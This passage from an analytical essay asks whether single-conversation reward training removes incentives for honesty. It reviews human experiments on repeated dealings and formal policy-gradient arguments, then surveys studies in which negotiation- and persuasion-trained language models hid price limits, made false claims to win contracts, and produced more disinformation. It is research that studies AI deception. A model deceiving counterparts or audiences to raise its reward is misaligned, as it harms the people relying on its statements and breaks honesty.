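These results show that people can be honest with partners they won't deal with again, but not how much more honest they would be if they expected to deal with them repeatedly. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, measured this difference by having some people keep the same partner and others change partners.

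In each round, a sender learned whether an investment was good or bad, which were equally likely, and recommended investing or not. The receiver then invested fully, partly or not at all, and afterward found out whether the investment had been good. The sender earned 1 from full investment, 1/3 from partial investment and 0 from none, whether the investment was good or bad. A receiver who learned nothing from the sender did best by investing partly. There was always a three-in-four chance of another round, so a pair could expect three more on average.

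Suppose the receiver invests fully when the sender reports a good investment and not at all when he reports a bad one. An honest sender averages 1/2 per round. If he lies about a bad investment, he gains 1 now, but the receiver stops listening and invests partly from then on, so the sender gets only 1/3 per round. He therefore loses 1/6 in each of three expected rounds, or 1/2 in total. This is less than the 1 he gains, so he lies.

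If the receiver still invests partly when the sender admits that an investment is bad, an honest sender averages 2/3 per round. A lie would gain him only 2/3 now and lose him 1/3 in each of the three later rounds, or 1 in total, so he tells the truth. Wilson and Vespa call the receiver's concession an "information rent". It resembles the arrangement Kivinen and Kuzmics describe, in which a buyer knowingly takes some bad items to keep the seller honest.

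Most pairs did not find this arrangement by themselves. The figures below come from Wilson and Vespa (2019), *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, and cover the last eight of the fifteen repeated games each person played.

| Version, all with a fixed partner | Senders truthful about bad investments | Receivers fully investing in good ones |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 26% | 28% |
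| Transfers of money allowed | 57% | 52% |
| Free chat allowed | 80% | 86% |

When senders could only make recommendations, most pairs were close to babbling, where the recommendations carry no information. Across all fifteen games, senders who kept changing partners lied about bad investments 79 percent of the time. Those with a fixed partner lied about 11 percentage points less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

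When partners could chat, about three-quarters of the conversations mentioned the information-rent arrangement, but only 7 percent of those mentioned a punishment for breaking it.

Wilson and Vespa also tried showing receivers, after each round, what the sender would have said if the investment had been of the other quality. A sender could then prove his honesty even in a round with good news. Truthfulness about bad investments rose only from 26 to 32 percent. The pairs' main difficulty was agreeing on how to share the gains from honesty, and seeing more of the sender's conduct didn't solve it.

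Of the honest and babbling outcomes that the folk theorem allows, people who couldn't discuss terms mostly ended up with the babbling one.

### Lies that nobody can expose

Wilson and Vespa's receivers discovered every lie, but in many real negotiations, the facts that come out later fit both the truth and the lie. Tergiman and Villeval designed a card game in which the chance of exposure depends on which lie a person tells. They recruited 579 people in Lyon across the main and follow-up experiments.

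A "project manager" sees three cards, each with a 50 percent chance of carrying a star, and announces how many stars there are. An investor with 100 tokens hears the announcement and decides whether to invest all of them. The computer then turns over one of the three cards for both players. If the investor has invested, a star pays the investor 300 tokens and a blank pays 30. The manager gets 30 tokens, plus 200 if the investor invests, whatever the card shows.

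Only a claim of three stars can be proved false, because a single blank card contradicts it. A manager who has two stars and claims three has a one-in-three chance of being caught, since one of the three cards is blank. Claiming two stars while holding none carries no risk, because a hand with two stars would also contain a blank.

The game lasted 27 periods, though players knew only that it would last between 20 and 40. Some managers kept the same investor throughout, and others got a randomly chosen investor each period. For managers who lied at least once, the table gives the share of opportunities in which they told each lie.

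| Lie | Chance of exposure | Random pairs | Fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 0 stars, claims 3 | 1 | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Has 1 star, claims 3 | 2/3 | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Has 2 stars, claims 3 | 1/3 | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Has 0 or 1, claims more but not 3 | 0 | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Managers who would meet the same investor again almost stopped telling the riskiest lies, but kept telling deniable ones nearly as often. This fits the detection threshold, since a lie with no chance of being exposed doesn't reduce future trust.

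Managers in fixed pairs had good reason to be careful. After catching a lie, their investors invested in the next period only 16 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent after periods in which they caught none. In random pairs, where the next manager was usually someone else, catching a lie made no significant difference to whether investors invested in the next period.

People punish liars even when it costs them money. After two rounds, Boles and colleagues told some responders the true size of the earlier pots, then announced two more unexpected rounds. Responders who learned they had been lied to accepted only 36 percent of the liars' next offers and earned an average of $6.45 in that round. Those who had been lied to without learning of it accepted 79 percent and earned $11.05, although the exposed liars offered no less than the unexposed ones. The comparison rests on only 25 pairs.

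Tergiman and Villeval conclude that reputation doesn't make managers more honest and only leads them to hide their lies better. Their evidence partly supports this. In fixed pairs, 47 percent of lying managers told only deniable lies and were truthful about three stars, compared with 9 percent in random pairs. But their figures imply that deniable lies made up about 22 percent of all announcements in both versions. The total share of untrue announcements fell from 50.4 percent in random pairs to 30.5 percent in fixed pairs, so truthful announcements mostly replaced detectable lies.

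Investors gained nothing from this improvement. They averaged about 155 tokens per period in both versions, and Tergiman and Villeval estimate that they would have averaged about 165 if they had known the truth. Investors in fixed pairs could put more trust in a claim of three stars, but they passed up good investments whenever they punished a manager.

Competition helped investors more. When each investor had the same two managers to choose from throughout, managers still made untrue announcements a third of the time. But an investor who caught one manager lying could turn to the other, and investors' average earnings rose to 180 tokens.

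In random pairs, 85 percent of the managers who lied did so even when there were no stars and the investor was certain to lose, so they were not lying only for the investor's benefit. Lying about a single star could have been a favor. With one star in three, investing is worth 120 tokens on average, more than the 100 an investor keeps by declining, yet few investors took that gamble when they knew the odds. A manager who reported two stars instead of one could have been helping them.

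The limited length of the game does not seem to explain the lying either. In a follow-up with two competing managers, each period from the twentieth onward had an 85 percent chance of being followed by another, which makes honesty possible in equilibrium. About 90 percent of managers still lied at least once, compared with 92 percent in the original version.

### What a good record earns on eBay

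On an auction site, a public record has to substitute for a shared history between buyer and seller. To measure what such a record is worth, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (*The value of reputation on eBay*, 2006) worked with a vintage postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities with no history.

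Across 198 pairs, 63 percent of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56 percent of those under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more to the established seller. Opening bids averaged about $13, so the established seller's record was worth about a dollar on a typical lot.

This experiment measured buyers' trust. It couldn't measure whether a record makes sellers honest, because the same dealer, with the same standards, sold under every name. The premium does give a seller something to lose, as the theory requires, but a dollar per lot won't deter someone who can gain much more by misdescribing one.

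Buyers also seemed to overlook negative ratings. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new identities one or two negative ratings for items that were not as described, and buyers paid them no less than new sellers with clean records. Yet a bad rating can help predict another. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no blemish received a neutral or negative rating in 0.7 percent of sales, compared with 2.5 percent for those with one earlier blemish.

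Laboratory studies come closer to measuring the effect of reputation on conduct. Resnick and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolton and others in which buyers decided whether to send money and sellers then decided whether to ship the goods. Sellers shipped more often when buyers could see their past behavior, but less often than when the same two people dealt with each other repeatedly. This result concerns shipping rather than truthfulness, and a seller who reliably ships may still exaggerate the quality of the goods.

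Misconduct also persists in markets where reputation should matter a great deal. Tergiman and Villeval cite a study of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, which found that about 7 percent had records of misconduct and about a quarter of those were repeat offenders.

### How much depends on the future

Managers with no stars give the clearest measure of how much honesty comes from expecting future dealings. Investors never invested after an announcement of zero, so a manager who told the truth gave up a good chance of 200 tokens. These managers told the truth in 30 percent of their announcements in random pairs and 57 percent in fixed pairs. On these figures, a continuing relationship accounts for a little under half of the honesty in fixed pairs, and the rest was present among near-strangers.

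The prospect of dealing with the same partner again explains less of the honesty in Wilson and Vespa's experiment. Senders were truthful about roughly 21 percent of bad investments when partners changed and 32 percent when they stayed the same, and that difference may be due to chance. Gneezy's experiment and the die-rolling studies involved no later dealings, so the prospect of them explains none of the honesty there.

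Fear of exposure is harder to separate from dislike of lying. In random pairs, investors responded to a claim of three stars 77 percent of the time and to a claim of two 65 percent of the time, so the bigger lie was more profitable. Yet managers with no stars claimed two 40 percent of the time and three only 26 percent of the time. They may have disliked being caught, even by someone they were unlikely to face next, or felt worse about a bigger lie. Boles and colleagues found that the prospect of exposure had a small effect on proposers. On a scale from 0 for no deception to 2 for an outright lie, proposers averaged 0.33 if the responder would later learn the size of the pot and 0.43 if not. The difference was negligible for responders.

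The studies differ most on how much dislike of lying matters. Abeler and colleagues treat it as one of two main reasons for honesty, while Tergiman and Villeval think it plays only a minimal role in markets, mainly because 92 percent of their managers lied at least once. That is a demanding test, since a manager fails it by lying once in 27 periods. But half of all announcements in random pairs were untrue, which is more than we would expect if dislike of lying affected managers as it affects people in dice experiments.

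The setting may be part of the explanation. Gaspar and colleagues report that people consider deception more acceptable when a negotiation feels competitive and when they expect the other side to deceive them. A manager who needs an investor's money is in a competitive situation, unlike someone reporting a die roll.

Fear of losing future dealings therefore seems to be one substantial reason for honesty among several. It mainly deters lies that a partner can catch, and only if the partners manage to settle on an honest arrangement. These experiments don't support the stronger claim, in the first premise of the argument about training, that this fear is the main reason.

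Practice may also matter. The die-rolling studies and Gneezy's experiment mostly record a person's first decision, whereas the managers made 27 decisions. Managers in random pairs lied about half the time over the whole game, but only 21 percent lied in the first period, which is close to the rates in one-off experiments.

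## What exactly does single-conversation scoring remove?

The argument's second premise is that training on single-conversation rewards involves no future dealings. To test this premise, we need to look at which consequences of a lie the training calculation includes.

### How an update favors a lie

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, θ, to raise its expected reward per episode, *J*(θ) = E[*R*(τ)]. Here τ is everything that happens in one episode, *R* is the score, and E means the average over all the episodes the model might produce. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this objective for models that work through long tasks and receive a single reward when the interaction ends. In ordinary chatbot training, where an episode is one prompt and one reply, the objective is the average score of the model's replies.

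The simplest way to raise *J* is a policy gradient method called REINFORCE. The model produces some replies, and training then moves θ in the direction

∇*J*(θ) = E[(*R* − *b*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)].

π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives reply *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that reply more likely. The baseline, *b*, is usually the model's expected score in that situation. Training makes a reply more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below.

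Suppose the seller is a model that lies about a bad item with probability *p*, and the buyer believes whatever she hears. A good item earns the model 4 and a bad one earns it 4*p* on average, so if the two are equally likely, its expected reward is 2 + 2*p*. For a bad item, the baseline is the average of 4*p*. If the model lies, it scores 4, which is above the baseline, so the update makes lying more likely. If it admits the defect, it scores 0, which is below the baseline, so the update makes honesty less likely and again favors lying.

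The exception is a seller who never lies. His honest replies all score the same, and training has no lies to compare them with. In conversational games, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues copied a conversation at a chosen turn into parallel branches, ran each branch to its end and compared the final rewards. With three branches and a seller who lies about one bad item in 100, only about 3 percent of the comparisons would include a lie. If he lies half the time, 75 percent would include both a lie and an admission. Lying can therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly.

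No branch continues into the next conversation, so if the seller loses trust there, that loss can't lower the score of the branch in which he lied.

### Ten meetings with one buyer

In the next case, the episode covers ten meetings with the same buyer, and the rewards from all ten are added up. She trusts the seller until she catches him in a lie, then buys nothing more. The table compares a buyer who discovers every lie before the next meeting with one who never discovers any.

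| What the seller does | Total if she discovers lies | Total if she never does |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | 20 | 20 |
| Always says "good" | about 8 | 40 |
| Tells the truth nine times, then says "good" | 22 | 22 |

A seller who always says "good" gets through two meetings on average before his lying ends the trade, so he earns only about 8. The most a seller can earn against a buyer who discovers lies is 22. Unlike the buyer in the unraveling argument, this buyer doesn't expect the last lie.

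If the seller lies at the same rate at every meeting, training on the ten-meeting total now favors honesty. If a completely honest seller started lying about one in 100 bad items, extra sales would add 0.2 to his total and lost trust would subtract 0.45. If he can also take account of which meeting it is, training favors honesty early on and lying at the end.

Adding up ten meetings has this effect only because the buyer remembers. If she never learns of the lies, constant lying is worth 40 over the ten meetings, twice as much as honesty.

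Her memory alone isn't enough either. Suppose she does discover lies, but the developers score each of the ten meetings separately. As long as she trusts him, his expected score for a meeting is 2 + 2*p*, so the updates favor lying. After she catches him, he scores 0 whatever he says, so the updates favor neither lying nor honesty. Training would push him toward a total score of about 8, when he could have scored 20.

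### Which stretch of time counts

A training run contains all the episodes and all the updates. An episode can be a single message (a turn), a conversation or several conversations. When the score covers only one turn, even the partner's next reply doesn't affect it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift toward "agentic" training, in which a model takes many steps, such as searching the web or using tools, and may earn rewards along the way. This makes episodes longer, but they still normally end with the task.

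In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer model to haggle with a fixed seller model. An episode ended when the two sides made a deal, either side quit, or they reached the turn limit. As in the haggling study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the reward was the share of the available gain that the trained model captured, with 0 for no deal. An offer above budget or a badly formatted reply scored −1.

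This reward doesn't depend on honesty either. In a sample reply Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the format, the buyer gives its budget as $50 in its private reasoning but tells the seller it can only pay $35. A human negotiator might well do the same, since people tolerate false claims about limits more than false claims about goods. But a human who expects to haggle with the same seller next month has a reason to make fewer such claims, and this reward doesn't give the model that reason.

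The period that developers call an episode may differ from the one training makes the model care about. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. For a run lasting from January 1 to July 1, this can't exceed six months, because updates can't respond to anything that happens after the run ends. It could be as short as one reply. Carlsmith adds that a model may still come to care about a longer period than training requires, much as some people care about the distant future although evolution never selected for it. The premise that each conversation is scored alone therefore describes what training rewards, but doesn't establish what a model ends up caring about.

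### Why retraining the buyer does not restore the penalty

Real buyers learn from experience. Developers could imitate this by retraining the buyer between rounds of the seller's training, so that a lying seller would face warier buyers later. This doesn't replace reputation, because the seller's updates don't penalize a lie for making later buyers warier.

Let *b* now stand for the share of buyers who buy when the seller says "good". His expected reward is *b*(2 + 2*p*). An ordinary update depends on how this reward changes as *p* rises with *b* held fixed. That rate of change is 2*b*, which is never negative. When retraining lowers *b*, the seller earns less and the push toward lying weakens, but it doesn't reverse, because the update doesn't count the fall in *b* as a result of his lying.

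Suppose buyers' distrust rises in step with his lying, so that *b* = 1 − *p*. Once they have reacted, his expected reward is 2(1 − *p*²), which is 2 if he is honest and 0 if he always lies. But each update still raises *p*, and each retraining of the buyers then lowers *b*, until he always lies and nobody buys.

The ordinary update leaves out the effect of *p* on *b*. At *p* = 1/2, it includes only a gain of 1 per unit increase in *p*. The missing term is −3, so including it would make the total −2 and move the update toward honesty.

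Foerster, Chen and colleagues proposed adding a term of this kind in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Their "naive" learners, which treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment, usually learned to cheat in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. The extra term estimates how a change in one player's policy would alter the other player's next learning step. When both players used it, they learned tit-for-tat and cooperated.

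Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, ran a related test in which two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per episode. Each copy saw the previous round's moves, and training updated both after every episode. They ended up cheating each other constantly and averaged 1 point per round, although each would have scored about 3 if both had cooperated. Playing 20 rounds with some memory of the partner was therefore not enough to produce cooperation. Mutual cheating is an equilibrium however long the game lasts, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with a partner who always cheats.

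Garcia Segura and colleagues then scored one player on its total over five episodes, so its reward included the effects of its partner's retraining. That player learned to keep its partner cooperating while cheating more and more, and averaged 3.96 per round to the partner's 0.10. When the researchers changed the payoffs to give that player its highest score for mutual cooperation, both players cooperated. The players only chose moves and didn't communicate, but the result suggests that counting a partner's later reactions, which single-conversation scoring leaves out, can reward dishonesty if it teaches the partner to act in the player's interest.

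### Stable and optimal policies

The seller's slide into constant lying is an example of a wider problem. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other would do better after the world reacts to each. For the seller whose buyers follow the rule *b* = 1 − *p*, always lying is stable, but honesty is optimal.

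Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if the world reacts weakly enough and the measure of error is well behaved. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points lie close together. With stronger reactions, retraining may never settle, and in one of their examples it alternates forever between two opposite predictions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that even a unique stable point can be the worst point of all, as it was for the seller.

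*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends both ideas to reinforcement learning. For example, a learner might choose between actions A and B, where choosing A more often lowers the reward for A and raises the reward for B. Always choosing B is stable, because both actions then give the same reward. But choosing A a quarter of the time would give a higher overall reward, because it raises the reward for B. Honest admissions are like A because they bring less reward today but make later claims more valuable. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work in this field used repeated retraining to reach stable policies, which fall short of the optimum.

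According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), training moves toward the optimum if the gradient includes the prediction's effect on the outcome, and toward a stable point if it doesn't.

The optimal forecast isn't always more honest than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 percent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. The stable forecast is 75 percent, and the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. The optimal forecast is about 83 percent, although the coin then lands heads only about 77 percent of the time. Exaggerating makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the error in the forecast.

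Perdomo and colleagues also show that, when people adapt strategically to a model, the optimum is what a leader would choose if it had to commit before everyone else responded. For the seller, the optimum is to commit to lying about two-thirds of the bad items, which earns him more than honest trade and leaves the buyers with no gain.

### When incentives leak between episodes

Developers may think they have confined a model's incentives to one episode when they haven't. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The algorithm counted only the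 current round's reward, so the agent should have learned to defect.

Plain REINFORCE did produce defection almost every time. Carlsmith explains in *Scheming AIs* that such algorithms, as far as he understands them, strengthen actions that score well within an episode, but not the earlier conduct that led to a favorable starting point. For the same reason, an update gives the seller no credit for the trust a buyer brings to the conversation.

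Krueger and colleagues then added an outer layer of selection called population-based training, which trains several agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Agents that cooperated had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so they scored better at selection.

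Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes produced the same effect with no outer layer. It keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Because an agent tends to repeat its actions, most of its cooperative moves came after earlier cooperation, when rewards were high. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

Krueger and colleagues mostly removed these leaks by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This worked poorly in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training improved predictions of readers' clicks partly by changing which readers stayed and what interested them.

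The agents in the prisoner's dilemma test had a single adjustable number, so the experiment shows that leaks can happen but is weak evidence of how common they are in training language models. But a company that trains several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one whose users return most often has added an outer layer of selection. That layer favors honesty if users discover lies and leave; otherwise it favors whichever version users trust most, even if that trust is undeserved.

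### What still restrains the model

A model caught lying can still lose reward within the conversation, but only if it could have earned more there. Suppose the buyer inspects a bad item before paying, exposes a lie with probability *c*, and then leaves. Admitting the defect earns the seller nothing, so lying is better unless exposure is certain. If the same conversation goes on to a second item, on which honest trade is worth 2, lying about the first is worth 6(1 − *c*) in total and admitting the defect is worth 2. Honesty about the first item is then better if *c* is above 2/3. On the last item, as at the last meeting, the seller has no later trade to lose.

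The model also starts with habits it learned before any reinforcement learning, by imitating a huge amount of human writing, including the words of people who had reputations to protect. It can therefore imitate a careful shopkeeper without having a business to protect. But it can also imitate a shopkeeper who bluffs, so this starting point favors honesty only as far as the writing does, and rewards can gradually remove any habit of honesty.

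Many developers slow this wearing away by subtracting from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. With the standard penalty, called KL divergence, the reward minus the penalty is highest when the seller's odds of lying about a bad item are *e*^(4/β) times their starting value. The table shows how often a seller who starts by lying about one bad item in 100 would lie after training.

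| Penalty strength (β) | Share of bad items he ends up lying about |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 97% |

The penalty preserves whatever the model did before, so it would also make a model that started out lying slower to stop. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training leaves the penalty out.

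Developers can train for honesty directly by scoring it. If a grader catches a lie half the time, a penalty of more than 8 outweighs the seller's gain of 4 on average. This should be feasible in a simulated negotiation, since the designers chose the private facts and can check statements against them. Statements about the real world are harder to check. A grader can also account for later effects by marking down replies that seem likely to reduce trust. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which a company rewards a model today for decisions that look good for long-term profit. The reward then depends on the grader's forecast of the consequences, which may be wrong.

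Finally, developers have future dealings with their customers. If customers complain that a chatbot misled them, the company may change the reward and train the model again. The company's concern for its reputation then discourages some of the lies that the model's own reputation would have discouraged, but only after the harm and only if someone noticed the lie. Rewards revised in response to complaints could therefore select for deniable lies, the kind that survived repeated dealings in Tergiman and Villeval's card game.

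## What happens to honesty when models are trained on conversation outcomes?

If the third premise is right, a model that learns from the results of its conversations should lie more wherever lying improves those results. An early hint came from *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls by talking, and rewarded each network for the value of the items it got. Some of the networks acted as if they wanted an item that was worthless to them, then gave it up as a concession. O'Connor and Carnevale had found nearly the same tactic among human negotiators.

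### Haggling over groceries

The most direct test so far is the haggling study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, in which the buyer's price limit is always above the seller's. In each round, the two sides each submit a price and a short message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint.

In some negotiations both sides knew both limits. In others only the buyer or only the seller knew both, and in the rest each side knew only its own limit and a range for the other's. Another language model, GPT-5.2, read the conversations and the true limits. It scored how truthful each side had been about a limit the other side didn't know, on the scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness).

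Five models with no special training in bargaining already scored badly on honesty. When one side knew both sides' limits, its average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26, close to the score for claims that are misleading but technically true. In a negotiation over a loaf of bread, a seller who could accept as little as $1.32 said it couldn't go below $2.30, and got that price. *PieArena* (2026) also found lying in negotiations between models without such training, at rates from about 11 percent for Grok 4 to about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

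This dishonesty doesn't seem to have helped the sellers. When a seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's, the seller got only 28 to 42 percent of the gap between the two limits. The same models did slightly better as sellers when both sides knew everything.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a different model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it only for its own share of the gap. In some runs they trained the buyer against a fixed, untrained seller, and in others they did the reverse. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, and compared each trained model with the untrained one on identical negotiations. The table gives the changes, with prices as shares of the gap, so with limits of $1 and $2, a change of 0.45 is 45 cents.

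| Trained side | Change in price, trained side knows both limits | Change in its honesty, same condition | Change in its honesty, each knows only its own limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.22 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 | −0.74 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 | −0.85 |

Prices moved in the trained side's favor, and its honesty fell in every case. On a five-point scale, a drop of 0.35 is modest and one of 0.85 is large.

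The CISPO seller lost the most honesty but gained less money than the GRPO seller. Its average share rose by 0.18, compared with 0.31 for the GRPO seller, partly because it lost more deals. When it made a deal, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit. Since the buyer's bid has to reach the seller's ask, these buyers must have bid more than the item was worth to them. A seller can easily exploit an untrained buyer that makes this mistake, even without lying.

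### Words or offers?

A further run trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. In one negotiation over a 5 kg bag of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. Before training, the seller sent a polite message about a fair price and asked for $5.50. After training, it was equally polite but asked for $7.00, and the deal closed at $6.50. The judge scored the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0, although the trained seller's opening message made no claim about its costs.

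Asking for $7.00 is greedy, but it isn't a lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues themselves conclude that in joint training the harm was in the offers, while the language stayed bland. If the judge treats an extreme price as a sign of dishonesty, part of the measured fall in honesty reflects greedier offers.

The untrained partners' scores also suggest that the judge's honesty scores depend on more than a speaker's truthfulness. When only the buyer was trained, the untrained seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 in some conditions. When the seller was trained with CISPO, the untrained buyer's score rose by as much as 0.2. The partners were still the same model, so their scores must have changed because the conversations did.

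The main runs replaced each reward with its rank among 16 attempts at the same negotiation. The cleanest result comes from training the GRPO buyer without this step. Its honesty still fell by 0.30, and the untrained seller's scores didn't change significantly. Training on profit therefore seems to have made this model less honest, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the only judge was another model.

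Training both sides together made the seller less honest without making the buyer warier. When each side knew only its own limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, and the buyer became slightly more trusting. The two sides also closed fewer deals. In one condition, the share of possible gains they realized fell from 90 to 83 percent. The largest loss, 14 percentage points, came when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer.

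### Other ways to bargain harder

Several teams have trained negotiators on similar rewards and focused on who gets the money. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a beauty product has a list price of $70 and the buyer has a budget of $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and offered its whole budget on its second turn. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, said it could "go no higher", and bought the product at $30.

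That last statement was false by $26. Liu and colleagues describe the behavior as persuasion. Across all the deals it made, the trained buyer captured 84 percent of the available gain, compared with 24 percent before training. The buyer first learned to make very low offers, then went through a period when sellers often refused to deal, and later learned to keep sellers talking while it held out for a low price.

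Rewarding one side's profit can also increase the two sides' combined gain. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained models as sellers to negotiate contracts with seven or more terms, where each side can give way on the terms it cares about less. For the two largest of their four models, about nine-tenths of the seller's gain came out of the buyer's share. When they tripled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, that fraction fell to about half and the combined value of the deals rose.

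Outcome training also doesn't always produce a tougher negotiator. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate example negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but reversed some of the improvement in share. The reward gave the model no reason to prefer walking away to accepting a bad price, so it learned to close deals.

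These studies show that lying is only one of several ways a model can raise its score, but they don't show whether truthfulness rose or fell overall.

### Selling to an audience that cannot check

Haggling models mostly lie about their limits, a kind of lie that people tolerate. False claims about goods are more serious. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for such claims in sales pitches, and also studied election messages and social media posts. They changed the weights (numerical parameters) of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about 8 billion weights each.

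For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model to imitate the winning message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. This method is simpler than the reinforcement learning described earlier, but it also favors the message that wins a single encounter. The audience saw only the messages, with no product description or news article to check them against.

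A separate model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the source material. In the table, the first figure after each arrow is for training on winning messages alone, and the second is for the version with audience feedback.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.4%, 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.0%, 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4%, 6.4% |
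| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.0%, 4.8% | 7.8% → 6.6%, 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases. The most striking is a 188.6 percent rise in social media disinformation, which reflects Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, even though its posts became more popular. Populist rhetoric in campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media rose for both models.

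The increases happened even though the models' prompts told them to stay truthful. But it isn't clear that the falsehoods won over the audience. Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more persuasive, beating the untrained model's pitches only about 50.1 percent of the time in one version and 50.5 percent in the other. Yet its rate of misrepresentation grew more than that of Llama, whose pitches won about 56 percent of the time. If training simply selected lies that persuade, we would expect Llama's rate to have grown more.

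Some of the examples look more like careless embellishment. A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Another put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78, a change unlikely to attract more readers. The untrained model mentioned neither the material nor the death toll. Training may have favored specific, vivid writing, and a model that includes more details has more chances to get one wrong.

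Human buyers also preferred the trained Llama's pitch, choosing it in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to the simulated audience, although it doesn't show whether false claims influenced people's choices.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also adapt to outcomes without any change to its weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only the prompts changed. Two models competed for a client's contract, each with a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. The client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them based on what they said. After a session, a bidder reviewed the exchange and its result, then rewrote its instructions once.

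In single-turn bidding, between 84 and 94 percent of sessions contained at least one false claim before any rewriting, even when the prompt didn't mention deception, so that share had little room to rise. Rewriting did make false claims more frequent. Among bidders whose prompts allowed deception, Qwen3-Max made false claims more often after rewriting, and its share of contracts won rose from 12 to 56 percent.

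Ying and colleagues also guided some bidders toward honesty as they rewrote their instructions, and found that the resulting honest strategies often failed in unfamiliar tasks, while deceptive ones carried over. This makes sense when the client can't check anything, because the same exaggerations work for any contract, whereas an honest bid depends on what the bidder can do. But the bidders had seen their rivals' pitches, so some of the extra wins may have come from learning what persuaded this client.

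### Rewarding honesty directly

The most encouraging results come from rewards that include honesty. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) began by measuring how often models deceive by default. A judge found deception in about 26 percent of turns across four tasks, which included persuading a buyer to visit a house and persuading a patient to live more healthily.

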